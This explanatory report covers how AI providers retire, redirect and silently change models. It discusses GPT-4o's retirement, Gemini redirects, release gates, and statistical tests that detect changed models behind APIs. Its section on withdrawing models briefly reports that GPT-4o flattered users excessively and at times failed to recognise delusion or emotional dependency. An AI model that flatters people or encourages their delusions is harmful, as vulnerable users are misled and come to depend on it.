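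On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models now had the warmth, creative ability and personality controls that its supporters had asked for. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were not persuaded and began building their own substitutes.

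The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because free users could not select it. If 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. ChatGPT also had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so even 0.1% was about 700,000 people.

OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users only 15 days' notice, compared with the 90 days it gave o3's users in May 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots until April 3. Companies that had to adapt their software therefore had seven weeks longer than users who were emotionally attached to the model.

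### Preserving choice or withdrawing the model

One reason to keep an old model available is that people use chatbots for different things. Willison quotes a user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work, roleplay and emotional nuance, and found that GPT-5 disrupted that work. An adult who knows a model's faults can reasonably prefer it. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment suggests that having the option to go back reduces distress. Ru argues that people may accept a change more easily when they have some say in it, though nobody has tested this directly.

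The case for withdrawing a model is strongest when its fault is dangerous. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had at times "[fallen] short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The people most at risk from such a model may also be the most determined to keep it. Suppose one user in 1,000 is vulnerable, and vulnerable users are ten times as likely as others to choose the old model. About one in 100 of its remaining users would be vulnerable. A warning label may not help them much, because people who are losing touch with reality are poorly placed to judge whether a chatbot is encouraging their delusions.

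Whether to roll back depends largely on whether the company can make the old model safe enough without changing what people like about it. OpenAI tried something similar when it began sending sensitive conversations to other models. Do and colleagues count this rerouting as a disruption in itself, because some users complained that it interrupted established conversations and moved them off models they preferred.

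A sensible rule is to let people choose between styles but require every available model to meet the same limits on severe harm. A legacy model that is merely old-fashioned or long-winded can stay as long as the company can afford to run it. One that encourages delusions should go immediately, or after a short transition if safeguards can contain the danger in the meantime. By this rule, OpenAI was right to withdraw HH within days, but removing GPT-4o without notice in August was a mistake, since the company then considered it safe enough to restore. OpenAI did not present GPT-4o's final retirement as a safety measure either, and it kept selling the model to developers.

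### What to tell users

Users need different information at each step. When the company starts investigating, it should describe the symptom and admit that it doesn't know the cause. When it edits the prompt, it should say that the edit is temporary. When it rolls back, it should identify the restored version, the improvements users will lose and any faults that remain. In April 2025 OpenAI could have written:

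> We are returning GPT-4o to its March 27 version because the April 25 version flatters people too much. The March version can also be too agreeable, and we are working on that. You will lose some recent improvements in science, mathematics and memory. Free accounts will change first and paid accounts later today.

OpenAI's actual release note gave the reason for the reversal but did not warn that the restored version could have the same fault.

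When a company retires a model, notice alone may not be enough. Do and colleagues found no clear link between poor communication and users' immediate distress. But when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old model, the odds of lonely language, relative to their earlier level, were 49% higher than when companies did offer help. This finding is tentative because it rests on only 19 events, but such help is cheap to provide. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets organizations keep selected older models for a limited period while they adapt. Individual users have had less help. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, found that no platform had deliberately designed a way for relationships with its chatbots to end.

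## Protecting an application that depends on a changing model

Developers whose products run on another company's model can choose which version to request and set requirements that a new version must meet before they adopt it, although they cannot decide when the model changes.

### What a pinned version keeps fixed

Pinning an application to a model snapshot protects it from retraining, such as the update that changed GPT-4's formatting in 2023. But the provider can still introduce faults in the serving software, as Anthropic did in 2025. It can also add a filter that blocks requests the pinned model previously answered, and it will eventually retire the snapshot.

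In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) looked for changes behind pinned model names. One of OpenAI's older APIs returns a now-deprecated code with each response that identifies the backend configuration. From March to May 2026, they sent one prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, using the same settings and account. The four that were dated snapshots each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 18.8% of a snapshot's responses.

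This does not show that the answers changed, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, and two configurations may behave identically. But a developer can't assume that every request to a dated snapshot reaches the same system.

### How much notice developers get

Notice periods vary widely even within one company. The following examples come from Google's release notes and, for November and December 2026, from the copy in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*:

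| Model | Announcement | Shutdown or redirect | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 18, 2026 | June 1, 2026 | 103 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | November 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 29 days |
| Veo 3, a video model | June 15, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | 15 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 1, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 14 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | February 26, 2026 | March 9, 2026 | 11 days |
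| Gemini Embedding 2 Preview | November 6, 2026 | November 6, 2026 | None |

Some developers had earlier warning. In May, the *model versions* page of Google's cloud documentation already listed Gemini 2.5 Pro's retirement date as "Not before October 16, 2026".

OpenAI and Anthropic retire models too. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and GPT-5, which was only 16 months old. OpenAI has given from 15 days' notice (for GPT-4o) to 90 days' (for o3) before removing a model from ChatGPT. A developer who can test and adopt a replacement within two weeks would be ready for most of these deadlines.

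### The redirected Gemini preview

Even a dated model name does not guarantee the same weights. In May 2025, developers reported that Google was answering requests for its March 25 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a newer model. Google confirmed this in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, its announcement of the May 6 version, writing that the March version "now points to the most recent version (05-06), so no action is required". Google disclosed the redirect there only once it was in place, so developers who learned of it from the announcement could not test the May version before their requests were redirected.

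The redirect apparently did not cover every route to the model. In the forum thread *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a developer found that responses from the free experimental version still carried the March label on May 7. A user in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* (2025) wrote that the March preview was also still available through Vertex, Google's cloud service.

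On June 26, Google redirected the March and May previews to the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had announced the May redirect nine days earlier, but some customers missed the announcement. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that the May preview's answers had become less detailed and less correct, and a reply confirmed the redirect.

Previews are temporary by nature, but Google has since done the same with stable models. On December 1, 2026, it began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and those for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Some developers had asked Google in July to keep 2.5 Flash. In *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), one wrote that Gemini 3 Flash did worse on their company's tests even after the prompts were changed.

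Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that a redirect is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces an obvious error on the first day, while a redirected application keeps receiving answers from a different model. But for a chatbot that suggests recipes, a similar model is better than an outage. An error is safer for software that pays invoices. Developers of such software should log the model version reported in each response and stop processing if it changes unexpectedly, although this works only if the provider updates the reported version when the model changes.

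### Written requirements and a gate

A provider cannot test every customer's application, so Chishti and colleagues propose that application developers set their own conditions for adopting a model. The developer writes a "production contract" that states the application's needs as measurable limits, and groups the tests by risk. A release gate blocks the new version if any group misses its limit. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, always follow the format of JSON (a strict text format that programs use to exchange data), and produce no security violations. If the new version fails, the developer can adapt the prompt, change the workflow or use a fallback, then test again.

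Ma, Yang and Kästner had already recommended regression tests and version control for prompts in 2024, after finding that providers' unannounced updates often made prompts work less well. Chishti and colleagues' risk groups resemble the data slices that Ma and colleagues favored, but come with a rule for what happens when a group fails.

Chishti and colleagues tried the method on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. In Claude's web interface, they ran 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output, three to five times each. Authentication and SQL functions stayed stable, but tasks involving JSON changed more. When given a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON. Opus 4.5 wrapped some outputs in extra metadata, which could break a program that expected the original layout.

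These are plausible failures, but the trial is too small to show how often they happen. Even five passes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. If two identical models each pass a task 80% of the time and are run five times each, there is about a 44% chance that only one will pass every run, which could look like a regression. The web interface also adds its own instructions and does not identify the snapshot, so the results may not carry over to the API. Chishti and colleagues call the trial exploratory and acknowledge they chose their thresholds by intuition.

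A required pass rate of 100% is especially problematic because the result depends so heavily on the number of tests. A model that produces valid JSON 99.9% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tests, so it would usually be rejected, but it would nearly always pass a test of 20 prompts. A better requirement specifies the highest acceptable failure rate and the number of tests needed to rule out a higher one.

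Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests at least 100 examples as a starting point for an early-stage application. A developer who adapts a prompt also has to rerun every group of tests, as his experiments show. Stricter instructions about output format improved data extraction in two small open models. But when Commey added generic rules to the prompt of one of them, Qwen 2.5, its score for answering from supplied documents with proper citations fell from 26 out of 30 to 9.

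The gate can stop a developer from adopting a new snapshot, but the provider can still change the model behind the current name, so the developer also needs a way to detect such changes.

### How to detect a silent change

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) allows for random variation by comparing whole sets of answers. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a trusted reference, then the same number from the API being tested. The reference can be the published weights if the model is open, but has to be the same API at an earlier date if it is closed.

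The test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token or character. It averages these matches among the reference replies (*R*), among the new replies (*N*) and between the two sets (*B*), then calculates:

difference = *R* + *N* − 2*B*

Suppose replies within each set match in 30 positions on average, but a reference reply and a new one match in only 22. The difference is then 30 + 30 − (2 × 22) = 16. If nothing has changed, the difference should be close to zero. To learn how large it could get by chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates it each time. The tester reports a change if the original difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%.

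With 250 replies from each source, the test typically detected 77.4% of changes such as compressing the weights to save memory, but it was much less able to detect the mildest compression. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each test cost less than $1. Differences were only moderately related to changes in programming accuracy, so detecting one does not prove that a model has become worse.

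*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reduces the test to 15 short requests. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest temperature, a setting that controls randomness, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it alternates. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. To find such prompts, the tester sends random ones three times each and keeps those that get different answers. To check for a change later, the tester sends five of them three times each.

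One prompt would be poor evidence of a change, because an unchanged model that is equally likely to return either of two tokens will return the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. This would happen on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 tests. In trials on nine small open models, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one 90% of the time, compared with 61% for Gao and colleagues' test at a similar cost and 50% for guessing. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

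Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected a Mistral model to an entirely different one. The method does not work on every endpoint, as they found suitable prompts for 78% of a larger set. Google also deprecated Gemini's temperature setting in July 2026.

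A newer test is better suited to detecting when a provider has substituted a different model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colors. Models differ in which items they choose most often, so the pattern of choices can identify the model. The test collects 50 answers to each of five questions and compares them with 1,000 stored reference answers per question. For four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, they estimated that a check costs between $0.003 and $0.048.

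For those models, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. This figure mostly reflects how well the test catches substitutes, since 15 of every 16 comparisons involved one. A 5% false-alarm rate on unchanged models would lower the score by only 0.3 points. At that rate, a developer who ran the test daily would get about 18 false alarms a year. Repeating each failed test with new answers would reduce that to about one. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead accumulates evidence over time in a way that allows continuous checking.

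Miao and colleagues' test can also raise an alarm when only the system prompt or another setting has changed. For GPT-6 Sol, it flagged every large change of this kind. This is useful to a developer who wants to know about any change, but the test does not identify the cause. After an alarm, the developer should run the application's own tests to check whether anything important has got worse.

A dishonest provider could recognize the test questions and answer them with the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, but the tester needs a complete copy of the reference model, so the method can't be used on closed models. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger solution, in which secure hardware signs each response together with a record of the configuration that produced it. This would require the provider's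 cooperation and equipment that is not yet deployed at commercial scale.

### A worked adoption decision

Suppose a company uses a model to turn 10,000 invoices a day into JSON, and the provider will retire the company's pinned version in 90 days. The company has two main requirements. The output must be valid JSON, which the company's software can check immediately. The model must also leave a field empty if the invoice lacks that information, because an invented invoice number would look valid and go unnoticed.

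The company runs both versions on 1,000 stored invoices from each of three groups, with these invented results:

| Group | Invoices per day | Invalid JSON, old → new | Invented values, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8,000 | 2.0% → 0.5% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Several pages | 1,500 | 6.0% → 2.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| Missing information | 500 | 2.0% → 2.0% | 1.0% → 8.0% |

Overall, the new version would reduce invalid replies from 260 a day to 80 but raise invented values from 16 to 51. An invalid reply does little harm because the software can retry it, but an invented value may lead to a wrong payment. The seven-point rise in the last group is too large to be chance, with a 95% interval of roughly five to nine points. The gate should therefore block the new version for invoices with missing information.

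The company can still use the new version for the other invoices. If it keeps the old version for the 500 difficult ones, it gets 80 invalid replies and 16 invented values a day, the lower figure in both cases. The company would need to recognize the difficult invoices before calling the model. A simple rule could check whether the scanned text contains an invoice number and a date. If the rule caught only 80% of the difficult invoices, there would be about 23 invented values a day, far fewer than 51. The model's own confidence would be less reliable, since Sheng and Lu found that no such signal worked for every task.

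The ordinary invoices need more testing first. One invented value in 1,000 invoices is compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.5%, or 38 a day. If the company tested 5,000 invoices and found five invented values, it could rule out more than about 17 a day.

Keeping two versions means maintaining and testing two prompts, and the company can do this for only 90 days. It should use that time to improve the new version's instructions about missing information, then rerun all three groups. If the new version still fails two weeks before the deadline, the company should try another model or have staff process those 500 invoices by hand.

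Developers should also test their fallback model regularly. In *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working* (2026), a developer whose software extracted JSON from scanned documents reported that the main model began failing in June. The software then tried its fallback, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which Google had shut down 17 days earlier.
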